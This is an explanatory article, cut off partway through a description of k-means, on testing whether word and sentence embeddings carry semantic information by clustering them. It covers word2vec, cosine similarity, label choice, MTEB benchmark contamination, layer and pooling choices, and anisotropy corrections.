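# Measuring the semantic information in word and sentence embeddings through clustering

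## What a clustering test of embeddings asks

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a language model uses to represent a word, a sentence or a longer text. The list often has hundreds of numbers, and a single number rarely stands for anything a person could name, but people can examine how the vectors are positioned relative to one another. A clustering test groups the vectors by closeness alone, then compares the groups with categories that people assigned independently, such as kinds of animal or topics of news. Researchers take a good match as evidence that the vectors carry information related to those categories.

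### From word use to vectors

Embeddings are based on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed it in the 1950s. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who has never seen the word, but finds it near garlic and rice in contexts where spinach and chard also appear, will correctly guess that it names a leafy green.

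*Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) divides Harris's claim into two parts, that words alike in meaning occur in similar contexts and that words in similar contexts are alike in meaning. A clustering test relies on the second part, which is riskier because "hot" and "cold" also occur in much the same contexts, despite their opposite meanings. In *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010), Turney and Pantel state a similar hypothesis for longer units, that texts with similar patterns of word frequency tend to have similar meanings.

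Word2vec, a software package from 2013, turns the hypothesis into a training procedure. It starts by giving every word in the vocabulary a random vector and then works through a large body of text. On reaching "apricot" in a phrase about apricot jam, it treats "jam" as a true neighbour and draws a few random words, say "aardvark", as false ones. From the vector *w* of the target word and the vector *c* of the candidate neighbour it computes the probability that the two really are neighbours:

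P = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

Here w·c is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The program then shifts the vectors slightly to raise the probability for "jam" and lower it for "aardvark". It keeps a separate vector for each word as a neighbour, which users often discard after training. Without any hand labelling, training moves the vectors for "apricot" and "peach" toward the same region if both words occur near "jam" and "pie", even if they never appear in the same sentence.

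Word2vec produces static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence, so the rodent and the computer device share the vector for "mouse". Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, counts this among the main limits of such models. Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer, which starts from static embeddings. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, describe how this works in RoBERTa-base, a small and much-studied model. A table holds one vector of 768 numbers for each of 50,265 tokens, which are words, parts of words and symbols. The network's layers then add information from the surrounding text to produce a contextual embedding, a vector for the word as used in that text. The noun and the verb "handle" start from the same static vector but end up with different contextual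 embeddings.

A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence or passage. Pooling is the rule for getting that vector from the vectors of the individual tokens. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares the two usual methods, averaging all the token vectors and keeping only the last one. Developers of dedicated sentence models usually add a further round of training on pairs of texts that belong together, which moves the vectors of paired texts closer together and those of unpaired texts further apart. A good clustering result is therefore less surprising from such a model than from word2vec, which learned only to predict neighbouring words.

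### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

The bars stand for a vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling u to (6, 8) doubles both the dot product and the length of u, so the similarity stays at 0.96. Similarity ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, and it is 0 for vectors at right angles.

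In one example, Jurafsky and Martin represent words by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near them in Wikipedia. "Information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry". *Usage*, a documentation page for the Sentence Transformers software library, shows a similar pattern for sentence embeddings, using a small model that turns any sentence into 384 numbers. A sentence about lovely weather and one about sunshine outside have a similarity of 0.67, although they share no content word. Their similarities to a sentence about a man driving to a stadium are 0.10 and 0.14.

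### The test on six titles

An early example of the test is small enough to follow by hand. In *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis*, Landauer, Foltz and Laham (1998) took the titles of nine technical memoranda, five on how people use computers and four on graph theory, a branch of mathematics. They counted how often each of twelve words occurred in each title, then applied singular value decomposition, which summarizes the counts along a few directions that account for as much of them as possible. Keeping two directions gives each title a vector of two numbers. The table shows six of the nine titles, with coordinates calculated from the published figures.

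| Title | Vector | Topic label |
|---|---|---|
| Human machine interface for ABC computer applications | (0.67, −0.15) | computer use |
| The intersection graph of paths in trees | (0.03, 1.12) | graph theory |
| A survey of user opinion of computer system response time | (2.04, 0.43) | computer use |
| Graph minors: A survey | (0.27, 1.35) | graph theory |
| Relation of user perceived response time to error measurement | (0.94, 0.28) | computer use |
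| Graph minors IV: Widths of trees and well-quasi-ordering | (0.07, 1.57) | graph theory |

The grouping step uses only the vectors, without the topic labels in the right-hand column. Three vectors point roughly along the first axis and three along the second. Every pair within a set has a cosine of at least 0.87, and no pair across the two sets exceeds 0.47. K-means, a common algorithm that divides vectors into a chosen number of groups around their averages, gives the same two sets as its best two-way division. The last step is to compare these groups with the topic labels, and they match exactly.

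In the table, the title on the human-machine interface and the one on perceived response time share none of the twelve counted words, so the cosine of their raw counts is 0. The two surveys share the word "survey", and the cosine of their raw counts is 0.24. In the two-number vectors, the two titles on computer use are more similar than the surveys, with a cosine of 0.87 compared with 0.39. The similarity between the computer titles comes from patterns across the collection, because the survey of user opinion contains "computer" together with "user", "response" and "time".

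### What follows from a match

The grouping algorithm receives nothing but the vectors. If a text's group nevertheless helps to predict its label, the vector must hold information about the label too. In symbols, with X for the vector, L for the label and g for the grouping rule:

I(X; L) ≥ I(g(X); L)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Grouping embeddings can lose information about the labels but cannot create it. A poor match between groups and labels therefore proves little about the embeddings, because the grouping may have lost the information.

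The match also has to be closer than chance would produce. Six titles can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random even split would reproduce the topics one time in ten. The example illustrates the test but is far too small to establish anything about the method that made the vectors.

Even a large and reliable match between clusters and a category supports only the claim that the embeddings contain "information related to the category". Grindrod and Grindrod sorted RoBERTa's static embeddings into 200 groups and compared them with people's ratings of words, including how taboo each word is. One group with an unusual spread of taboo ratings consisted of medical terms such as "cancer" and "tumour", and taboo was a by-product of the subject. They warn that a group may reflect a property that is only correlated with the one being tested.

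Treating a match as evidence about meaning assumes that closeness in the embedding space reflects meaning. How far it does depends partly on training. Jurafsky and Martin report an experiment in which word2vec was trained using two words of context on either side of each target word, and the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools. With five words on either side, they were "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". Both results reflect meaning in some sense, but a test that used kinds of institution as its categories would favour the narrower window. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) explains that in some models, including BERT, most vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences have high cosines. A cosine of 0.8 may therefore indicate a close relation in one model and none in another.

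The labels must also be semantic, and it is not always clear whether they are. One of Grindrod and Grindrod's groups contains words of praise such as "fantastic" and "magnificent", and approval is plausibly part of what those words mean. Another contains the names of politicians. Obama and Putin both held office, but this is arguably a fact about the world rather than part of what their names mean. Grindrod and Grindrod concede that embeddings blur this distinction.

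The assumption that fails most often in practice is that no surface feature explains the match. Besides groups united by meaning, Grindrod and Grindrod found groups made up only of capitalised words, and others whose members all end in "-ing" or "-ed". Word overlap can also group sentences. Sentence Transformers' *Clustering* shows sample groups from a large set of questions posted online, including a group of 83 questions about improving one's English. The questions shown repeat the words "improve my English" almost verbatim, so word overlap alone could have produced the group. Rizwan and colleagues tested this possibility with sentences that share most of their words but differ in what they assert. They found that overlap still inflates similarity, even in models trained to measure it.

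A text's origin can interfere in the same way. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, combined summaries of US congressional bills with senators' tweets and grouped the embeddings by k-means. Some groups consisted mainly of bill summaries and others mainly of tweets, regardless of subject. If all the texts on immigration had been bill summaries and all the texts on health had been tweets, the groups would have matched the topics because of the texts' origin rather than their subject.

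### Presence, organisation and understanding

People who report that embeddings "capture" a category may be making any of three claims. The weakest, presence, is that some procedure could recover the category from the vectors. A stronger claim, organisation, is that the category shapes the distances between vectors, so that its members lie closer to one another than to other items. The third, understanding, is that the system using the vectors grasps what the words mean.

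Another experiment by Fan and colleagues shows that embeddings can contain information about topic without grouping texts clearly by topic. They embedded newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders labelled with 21 policy topics, and scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, on which random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match 1. MiniLM, the small model used for the weather sentences above, scored 0.10. Its score rose to 0.21 after they applied a transformation that removes all the information about a text's source that a linear classifier could use. The transformation used the source labels but not the topic labels, and applied the same rule to every vector, so it cannot have added information about topic. The vectors already contained that information, but differences between sources accounted for much of the distance between texts. All ten models in the study improved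 on this task, though MiniLM's 0.21 is still far from a perfect match. Fan and colleagues knew where each text came from; *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) examines the harder case in which a method has to infer the source from the layout of the vectors.

Finding that semantic information is present in embeddings, or that embeddings are organised by it, does not settle whether a model understands words. The two-number vectors for the memoranda are organised by topic, but they come from a table of twelve words and nine titles, and hardly anyone would say that table understands graph theory. A large model does much more with its vectors than store them. Whether that makes a difference is a philosophical dispute that cluster scores alone cannot decide. Grindrod and Grindrod avoid the dispute by stipulating a sense in which language models understand words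 and asking what such understanding consists of.

Researchers who want to test only whether embeddings contain a property often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict the property from the embeddings. The labels help the probe find one direction among 768 along which nouns differ from verbs, even if that direction contributes almost nothing to the overall distances and k-means would probably miss it. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) tests both presence and organisation, using sentences of four grammatical types. It trains a linear classifier to identify the type, where chance accuracy is 25%, and separately compares distances within a type to distances between types to examine how the embeddings are organised.

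Probes trained on labels can do about as well on randomly invented labels as on real linguistic ones, according to earlier work described in *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025). A careful study therefore also runs a control task with made-up labels and looks for a gap between the two scores. Probes are also limited to properties that someone thought to label, which is why Berger (2020) argues for clustering in *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings*. He grouped BERT's contextual embeddings of the words in a book on Scottish cathedrals and let three graduate students browse the result. One student found groups for dates, religious terms such as "church" and "chapel", and the structures of buildings, none of which Berger had specified beforehand.

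## Choosing the texts and the reference labels

The reference labels determine which kind of semantic information a clustering test can detect. For example, submarines belong with sharks if the labels group things found underwater, but with trucks if they group things that run on diesel. *Distilling Semantic Concept Embeddings from Contrastively Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Li, Bouraoui and colleagues, 2023) uses both pairings to illustrate that the words most similar to a given word depend on the property being considered. Both groupings are valid, so a clustering can be scored as right or wrong only against a chosen set of labels.

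### Kinds of label

For single words, the main choice is between taxonomic and thematic labels. Taxonomic labels group things of the same kind, such as a robin and a sparrow, which share features and functions. Thematic labels group things that play complementary roles in one situation, such as a doctor and a hospital. *Semantic Relatedness and Taxonomic Word Embeddings* (2020) and *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) both make this distinction, and the 2026 paper adds that taxonomically similar words can replace one another in many contexts. For example, "sparrow" can replace "robin" in most sentences about gardens, whereas "hospital" cannot replace "doctor" in "the doctor washed her hands".

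Taxonomic and thematic labels can divide the same words differently. For example, taxonomic labels would group robin with sparrow as birds, doctor with nurse as occupations, and nest with hospital as structures. Thematic labels would group robin, sparrow and nest under bird life, and doctor, nurse and hospital under medical care. An embedding space arranged by theme would therefore score badly against the taxonomic labels even if it represented meaning well.

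*Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023) argues that models trained only on ordinary text mainly encode thematic relations. The "Hogwarts" experiment suggests that this depends on how the models are trained, since the word's nearest neighbours were taxonomic with the narrow context window and thematic with the wider one.

For sentences and longer texts, the reference label is usually the topic. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a public collection of tests with a leaderboard. Its clustering tests include the title "Vertical shift and simultaneous Diophantine approximation on polynomial curves", which has the label "math".

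Other labels record what a writer feels or wants. MTEB includes tweets labelled with one of six emotions and questions to a bank labelled with one of 77 intents, such as activating a card. MTEB uses these labels to train and score classifiers, but a tester could also cluster the texts and compare the clusters with the labels. A tweet about feeling inhibited in someone else's kitchen is labelled "sadness", though another reader might have chosen "fear". MTEB also includes commands to Amazon's Alexa assistant, with one set of labels for the intent and another for the general theme. Asking for a song and asking who sings it have the same theme but different intents.

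Labels can also name a relation between two entities. An, Kalinowski and Greenberg (2021), in *Clustering and Network Analysis for the Embedding Spaces of Sentences and Sub-Sentences*, used 111,610 *New York Times* sentences with labels for 24 relations, such as a person's place of birth. One sentence describes the chess champion Bobby Fischer's outburst at a news conference in Reykjavik, Iceland. Its label is "contains", because Iceland contains Reykjavik. A good embedding of the whole sentence would probably lie near other sentences about Fischer or chess, which would count as an error in this test. The labels came from automatic matching with Freebase, a database of facts, and no one judged what each sentence was about. An and colleagues also embedded just the words from one entity to the other, which averaged 11 words, compared with 39 for the full sentences. These fragments generally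 clustered better by relation.

Finally, labels can describe a property of the sentence itself, such as its tense. In *Unveiling Semantic Information in Sentence Embeddings*, Zhang, Burian and colleagues (2024) used COSTRA, a set of 6,968 Czech sentences built from 126 originals. One original means "Four members of my family lost their lives". The set includes 13 kinds of change, such as moving the event into the future, making it merely probable, forbidding it or stating the opposite. The embeddings mostly grouped by original sentence, because versions of one sentence share most of their content. To examine the changes, the researchers subtracted the original's embedding from that of each version and compared the differences. Testing for tense may therefore require clustering something other than the raw embeddings, such as these differences.

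### Where the labels come from

Labels for words often come from psychology. Researchers collect category norms by asking ordinary people to name members of a category or to judge how well an item belongs to it, as Rosch and McCloskey and Glucksberg did. BM, a common test set for word categories, is based on norms that William Battig and William Montague published in 1969, for which students listed members of 56 categories. For AP, another common set, Abdulrahman Almuhareb and Massimo Poesio chose 402 nouns from 21 classes of WordNet, a database in which lexicographers arranged English words by kind. Both sets use taxonomic categories, although BM reflects what comes to people's minds and AP reflects an expert classification.

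Labels for texts more often come from categories that people created to help readers find things. Muennighoff and colleagues took theirs from the subject categories of the scientific paper archives arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv, and from 199 discussion groups on Reddit, 121 question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network and 20 internet newsgroups. A question about a Linux command could go on either Ask Ubuntu or Unix & Linux, two Stack Exchange sites, and its label records only where the author posted it.

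Filing labels are plentiful and free, and they now dominate the field. The eight clustering tasks in the current English version of MTEB, listed in *ULME* (2026), all use texts from archives or forums. In each task, the model's instruction is to represent the text "for topic clustering". A high clustering score on this benchmark is therefore evidence that the embeddings capture topic, but little evidence that they capture emotion, tense or the difference between birds and nests.

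### One set of texts, several correct groupings

The six invented headlines below have three sets of labels, all of them correct.

| Headline | Topic | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local runner wins the Paris marathon | sport | France | Paris marathon |
| Heat slows the field at the Paris marathon | sport | France | Paris marathon |
| Berlin marathon draws a record crowd | sport | Germany | Berlin marathon |
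| French voters choose a new parliament | politics | France | French election |
| German coalition loses its majority at the polls | politics | Germany | German election |
| German parties open talks after the vote | politics | Germany | German election |

If the embeddings divide the headlines perfectly into sport and politics, the grouping has an adjusted Rand index of 1 against the topic labels, 0.38 against the events and −0.11 against the countries, which is slightly worse than chance. A tester who had only the country labels might wrongly conclude that the embeddings were useless.

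*Real-time News Story Identification* (2025) describes this problem in real news. Reports of different sports events in Paris and Berlin read alike, while reports of the same election from opposing viewpoints may share little wording. Documents can also be validly grouped by attributes other than subject, such as the author's mood, age or gender. *Which Clustering Do You Want?* (2014) points out that nearly all text-clustering algorithms nevertheless return only one grouping. Some newer embedding models address this by accepting an instruction that states the purpose of the embedding.

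*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) gives an idea of how far embedding clusters can differ from the groups a study needs. It grouped full news articles about companies, using the MiniLM model and a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7, and obtained 22,147 clusters. About a third of them mixed articles from searches for different companies, and roughly one in seven mixed different sets of topic keywords. Also requiring the same company, the same topic and publication within a year raised the number of clusters to 51,978. The embeddings had grouped the articles by general similarity, as intended, but this was too broad for the study.

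### Faults in the texts and labels

A classifier can sometimes identify a label from vocabulary alone. In COSTRA, a sentence about the past may begin with "In those days", and one about the future may contain "one day". Zhang and colleagues checked for this by training the same classifiers on TF-IDF vectors, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in many texts. The TF-IDF vectors did about as well as the sentence embeddings at identifying past, future, possibility and prohibition. The embeddings may still represent tense, but spotting particular words could work as well on these sentences. For sentences rewritten in more general terms ("Four people died"), one of the two embedding models, LaBSE, did better than the word counts, which is better evidence that its embeddings capture more than vocabulary. A tester can make the same comparison for clustering by also grouping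 the word-count vectors to see how much the embeddings add.

When categories overlap, errors concentrate between particular pairs of labels. For example, MTEB's bioRxiv set contains a title about the link between a gene and autism, based on gene expression and mouse behaviour. Its label is "neuroscience", although bioRxiv also has a category for genetics. If most of a test's errors fall between two overlapping categories like these, the boundary between them is a more likely cause than the embeddings. People who sort texts by hand also disagree about such cases, as the HUME benchmark has measured.

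A related fault arises when a text has several topics but the test allows only one. An arXiv paper can belong to several categories, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept only the first. A paper filed under artificial intelligence and then under statistics therefore counts as an error if it is clustered with the statistics papers. A tester can find such cases by checking the discarded categories of misplaced texts, or avoid them by using only papers with a single category. The breadth of the categories also affects how hard the test is. MTEB has separate splits for telling mathematics from physics and for the much harder task of telling algebraic geometry from functional analysis, and averaging the two hides the difference.

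Uneven category sizes are harder to detect from a single score. *Content-driven, unsupervised clustering of news articles through multiscale graph partitioning* (2018) compared its own grouping of 9,201 Vox articles with the categories that two commercial services assigned. The services put many articles into large, vague classes such as "News" and "Entertainment". K-means will tend to split a large class like these and merge small ones, even where its groups are more informative than the labels. Comparing group sizes with category sizes usually reveals the problem.

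In *MMTEB*, a large multilingual expansion of the benchmark, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) used a simple screen for faulty tasks, running two standard models on each new task. They looked more closely at a task if a score was within 2% of random or nearly perfect, or if the two models scored about the same. They did not automatically exclude tasks with poor scores, because some tasks are difficult.

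### Test data in the training data

An embedding model's training data may include the test texts or their labels. If it includes both, the score partly reflects memorisation. More often, developers train the model on other texts from the same source, labelled with the same categories. A model that has learned from thousands of arXiv papers which ones share a category will group new arXiv papers by category too. The result still shows that the embeddings are organised by those categories, but not that this organisation came from learning language in general.

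LG AI Research's *LGAI-EMBEDDING-Preview Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained on clustering data from arXiv, bioRxiv, medRxiv, Reddit, Stack Exchange and 20 Newsgroups, the same sources that MTEB uses. The training instructions named the kind of label, such as the main and secondary category of an arXiv paper. LG left out the test splits. However, MTEB has no training split for its three sets of scientific papers, so anyone who wants training examples from them has to collect papers from the archives and check that none are in the test sets.

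LG's model averaged 59.25 on the eight English clustering tasks. E5-mistral-7b-instruct, which was built on the same general language model but trained far less on the benchmark's datasets, averaged 51.44. The overlap between LG's training data and the benchmark may explain part of the gap, but LG also changed the training method. NV-Embed-v2, which has the same base model, scored 47.66 in LG's comparison, although its developers had also trained it on benchmark data of this kind.

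In *Gemini Embedding*, Lee, Chen and colleagues at Google (2025) report that they left many MTEB datasets out of training because each improved results only on its own test split. They attribute this mainly to leakage or peculiarities of the dataset. Their model still scored 59.39 on the clustering tasks in LG's comparison, so a high score does not require training on all of the benchmark's sources.

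Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, found that the highest-ranking models on the older English benchmark owed their scores to training on its tasks. They propose a "zero-shot score" to make such overlap visible:

z = 1 − n_train / n_total

Here n_train is the number of benchmark datasets on which the model trained and n_total is the number in the benchmark. E5-mistral-7b-instruct scores 95% on the current English version because it trained on two of the 41 tasks. The measure is coarse, since a model trained on all eight clustering sources and nothing else in the benchmark would still score 80%, even though all its clustering results would be on familiar data. For a clustering test, it makes more sense to calculate z over the clustering datasets alone.

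The calculation also depends on developers disclosing their training data. *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for video embeddings, lists 33 models: 11 report no overlap, 15 disclose some (up to 65%), and 7 do not name their training datasets in enough detail to tell. Even full disclosure would not show whether a model had seen the test texts, according to *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), because many embedding models start from language models trained on much of the public web, which may include those texts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that one general language model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, answered the first question of a well-known exam benchmark and then wrote out the next three in order. This is only indirect evidence about embedding models.

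Rewriting the test texts makes any remembered wording less useful. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) had a language model paraphrase, summarise, expand or translate the test texts before scoring. English scores fell by 8.4 points on average across all kinds of task, or by 4.6 without the translations. A model that had never been trained on the texts could also be sensitive to changes of wording, so the drop does not measure memorisation. A paraphrased arXiv abstract still belongs to the same arXiv category, so rewriting cannot remove the benefit of having trained on the categories.

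Another approach is to keep test data secret. InfoQ (2025) reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had launched a benchmark for search tasks with both public and private datasets. MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard has since temporarily removed the column for private results. *Causal2Vec* (2025) instead compares only models trained on public search data, so that clustering is a task none of them was trained for. Someone running a small test can collect texts published after the model's release and label them with new categories.

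### What to record

A tester should settle the labels before looking at any groups, because some set of labels will match almost any grouping by accident. Enevoldsen and colleagues required contributors to state where each dataset and its annotations came from and under what licence. For a clustering test, the record should also include:

- the kind of information the labels represent, and any other groupings the same texts would support
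- who assigned the labels and for what purpose, and how the tester chose one label for a text that had several
- the number of texts in each category, and which texts or categories the tester left out
- the exact versions of the dataset and the model, since MTEB's maintainers issue new versions when they find duplicates or wrong labels
- the score of plain word counts on the same texts and labels
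- whether the model trained on the test texts, on other texts from the same source or on the same categories, with "unknown" as a separate answer from "no"

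## Producing the vectors and grouping them

After choosing the texts and labels, a tester has to decide which vectors to take from the model and which algorithm to group them with. Either choice can change the score more than switching to a better model would.

### Layers

A transformer passes a text through a series of layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token. BERT-base, a common test model, has 12 layers. Most users take the vectors from the last layer, but that layer is trained mainly to predict hidden or following words, so an earlier one may better represent the text as a whole.

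*Layer by Layer* (2025) compared every layer of three models on MTEB's tasks. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports a similar advantage for intermediate layers in the newer Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

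Part of this advantage comes from choosing the layer after seeing the scores. If a model had 30 equally good layers and the scores varied a little by chance, the best of the other 29 would nearly always beat the last one. The gain can also be small. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, found that choosing the best layer for each task would have gained only 3.0 points on average over the last layer in encoder models such as BERT. A rule that chose the layer from the shape of the unlabelled vectors gained 1.2 points.

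Batra and colleagues compared layers using probes, but clustering may favour a different layer because it depends on distances between vectors. Rizwan and colleagues found that clustering scores generally rose with depth, although they fluctuated between adjacent layers. A layer near the end is a reasonable default, and choosing the best one requires separate texts from those used in the test.

A tester can also combine layers. In *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025) used k-means to group the texts within each of six sets of short texts, including news titles and programming questions. They measured accuracy as the share of texts in the right group after the best one-to-one pairing of groups with labels. Average accuracy was 50.6% with BERT's last layer alone and 57.0% with the mean of its first and last layers.

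### Pooling

The most common pooling rule averages the vectors of all the tokens. With static embeddings this loses word order, so "dog chased human" and "human chased dog" get the same vector. Contextual embeddings partly avoid the problem because each token's vector reflects the words around it.

Another rule keeps only the vector of a special token that BERT and similar models place at the start of every text. BERT's developers trained this token to indicate whether one sentence follows another, a narrow task, and without further training it summarises a text poorly. *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) tested both rules on LayoutLM, a model that takes in a document's text and page layout. K-means groups reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.71 with averaging and 0.55 with the special token. The best layer also depends on the rule. In Batra and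 colleagues' probing runs, it was usually early with averaging and late with the special token.

Models that generate text usually process it from left to right, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. Even so, Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues (2025) found in *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* that this vector performed badly as the text's embedding without help. They tested two small general models on 21 English clustering datasets from MTEB. The table gives average scores out of 100.

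| Preparation | Llama-3.2-1B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, last token | Qwen3-0.6B, average | Qwen3-0.6B, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 28.9 |
| Clustering prompt | 45.3 | 46.8 | 38.6 | 30.7 |
| Clustering prompt and training on pairs | 52.7 | 53.9 | 48.8 | 50.9 |

The prompt placed each text inside a sentence saying that it "belongs to the following cluster". This raised Llama's last-token score by 13.6 points, probably because the last token's vector now had to help predict the name of a group. The prompt did not improve the scores from averaging, because every average included the prompt's own words. The wording mattered a great deal, since putting "Cluster the text" in front gave a last-token score of only 32.8. The worst method added an end-of-text marker and used its vector without a prompt, which scored 23.4 for Llama.

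Each training pair consisted of a Wikipedia sentence and a language model's reworking of it, such as a paraphrase or a simpler explanation. After this training, the two pooling rules did about equally well. Roth and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the remaining difference of 1.2 points for Llama could be due to chance.

Which rule works better can also depend on how the model was trained. *Text2Token* (2025) reports that its training method works better with the last token, whereas LLM2Vec, another way of turning general models into embedding models, works better with averaging. More elaborate pooling may not help, since *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) found that plain averaging did better than a rule that learns how much weight to give each token. It is safest to use the pooling rule the model was trained with, or averaging if it was trained without one.

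A simple refinement is to give rare words more weight in the average. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius weighted each token by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the token. A token that occurs in every text gets a weight of log 1 = 0. With these weights, BERT's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 60.7%. Rescaling the resulting vectors to the same length raised it to 63.4%.

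### General models and models trained for similarity

Training a model to place related texts close together usually helps clustering, but the variety of the training texts also matters. Muennighoff and colleagues scored groups by V-measure, which combines the purity of the groups with how completely each category is kept together. On a scale of 0 to 100, BERT averaged 30.1 and MPNet, trained on many kinds of text pair, averaged 43.7. SimCSE, trained on only one kind of sentence pair, averaged 33.4, although it agreed with people's similarity ratings nearly as well as MPNet did. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a model trained this narrowly places texts on unfamiliar topics poorly.

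Weighting and rescaling the vectors from a general model such as BERT can close much of the gap with a sentence-embedding model such as SimCSE. On Stankevičius and Lukoševičius's six datasets, BERT scored 63.4% with this treatment, compared with 59.8% for untreated SimCSE. Similar treatment raised SimCSE's score to 64.0%. Both treated scores are the best of many combinations tried on the same test sets, so they are somewhat optimistic.

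The same study also tested a baseline that gave every token a random vector and each text the average of its tokens' vectors. These vectors contain no information about what words mean, so two texts come out as similar only if they share tokens. With weighting and other adjustments, the random vectors still scored 49.5% on average. On the titles of Stack Overflow programming questions, the best version of the random vectors scored 70.6% and the best version of BERT scored 59.9%. These titles are short, and the name of a programming language can give away the category. On news titles, the random vectors scored 43.4% and BERT scored 86.8%, which is much better evidence that BERT's vectors capture similarity between different words.

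### Anisotropy

Researchers call embeddings anisotropic when they lie in a narrow cone, as BERT's do. This makes the cosines between them high, and the usual remedy is to subtract the mean of all the vectors from each one. Suppose two headlines about sport have the vectors A = (9, 2) and B = (11, 2), and two about politics have C = (9, −2) and D = (11, −2). The mean of all four is (10, 0), and subtracting it gives (−1, 2), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (1, −2).

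| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after | Straight-line distance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (both sport) | 0.999 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| A and C (different topics) | 0.906 | −0.60 | 4.00 |
| A and D (different topics) | 0.922 | −1.00 | 4.47 |

All the cosines are above 0.9 before the subtraction, but afterwards the topics are easy to tell apart. A is also closer to D than to C before the subtraction, and closer to C afterwards.

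The distances in the last column stay the same because subtracting one vector from all the others just moves the whole collection. K-means uses these distances, so subtracting the mean has no effect on it unless the tester also rescales every vector to length 1. For vectors of length 1, distance and cosine are directly related:

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

After rescaling, therefore, any correction that changes the cosines also changes the distances that k-means works with.

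How closely embeddings crowd together varies widely between models. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. When every embedding has length 1, the squared length of this average is the mean cosine between two randomly chosen sentences. The average had a length of 0.85 for one multilingual E5 model and 0.19 for MiniLM, so the mean cosines were about 0.72 and 0.04.

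High cosines do not necessarily make the groups worse. Ait-Saada and Nadif found in a 2023 study of text clustering that making vectors more isotropic, or more evenly spread over all directions, does not always improve the result. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) describes their finding and later work that suggests evenly spread vectors tend to be better for similarity ratings and search, but less suited to classification and clustering.

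Stankevičius and Lukoševičius's results for BERT fit this pattern. The table compares clustering accuracy with the correlation between cosines and people's similarity ratings, both out of 100, for the average of the first and last layers.

| Treatment | Clustering accuracy | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| Rescaling each vector to length 1 | 59.7 | 61.3 |
| Subtracting the mean and removing the two main directions | 57.0 | 64.3 |
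| Giving each number a mean of 0 and the same spread | 57.8 | 65.1 |
| Whitening | 33.1 | 64.7 |

Whitening transforms the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and their numbers are uncorrelated. In the headline example, the vectors differ from the mean by 2 along the direction that separates the topics and by 1 along the other. Whitening makes both differences 1, so A is as far from B as from C, and the direction that separates the topics no longer stands out. Something similar probably happened to BERT's vectors. When Stankevičius and Lukoševičius computed the transformation from Wikipedia text instead of the test texts, accuracy fell only to 56.2%.

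Ren and colleagues tested a milder correction on 38 models, most of which they chose because their mean vectors were long. They removed each embedding's component along the mean direction and rescaled the result to length 1. They give no separate average for clustering, but clustering tasks were among those that improved for the largest share of models. The gains were small, with average changes across all kinds of task ranging from −0.05 to 0.69 points in the five models they studied most closely. Whitening made all five worse, by 0.6 to 5.2 points. For clustering, rescaling to length 1 is a sensible default and removing the mean direction is worth trying on models whose embeddings are strongly crowded together, but full whitening is a poor choice.

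### K-means

K-means divides the vectors into k groups so as to make the following total as small as possible:

J = Σ_j Σ_(x in group j) |x − m_j|²

Here m_j is the average of the vectors in group j, known as its centre, and J adds up the squared distances from all the vectors to their own centres. Checking every possible division would take far too long, so the standard procedure improves an initial guess:

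1. Pick k starting centres, for example k of the vectors at random.
2. Assign each vector to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it.
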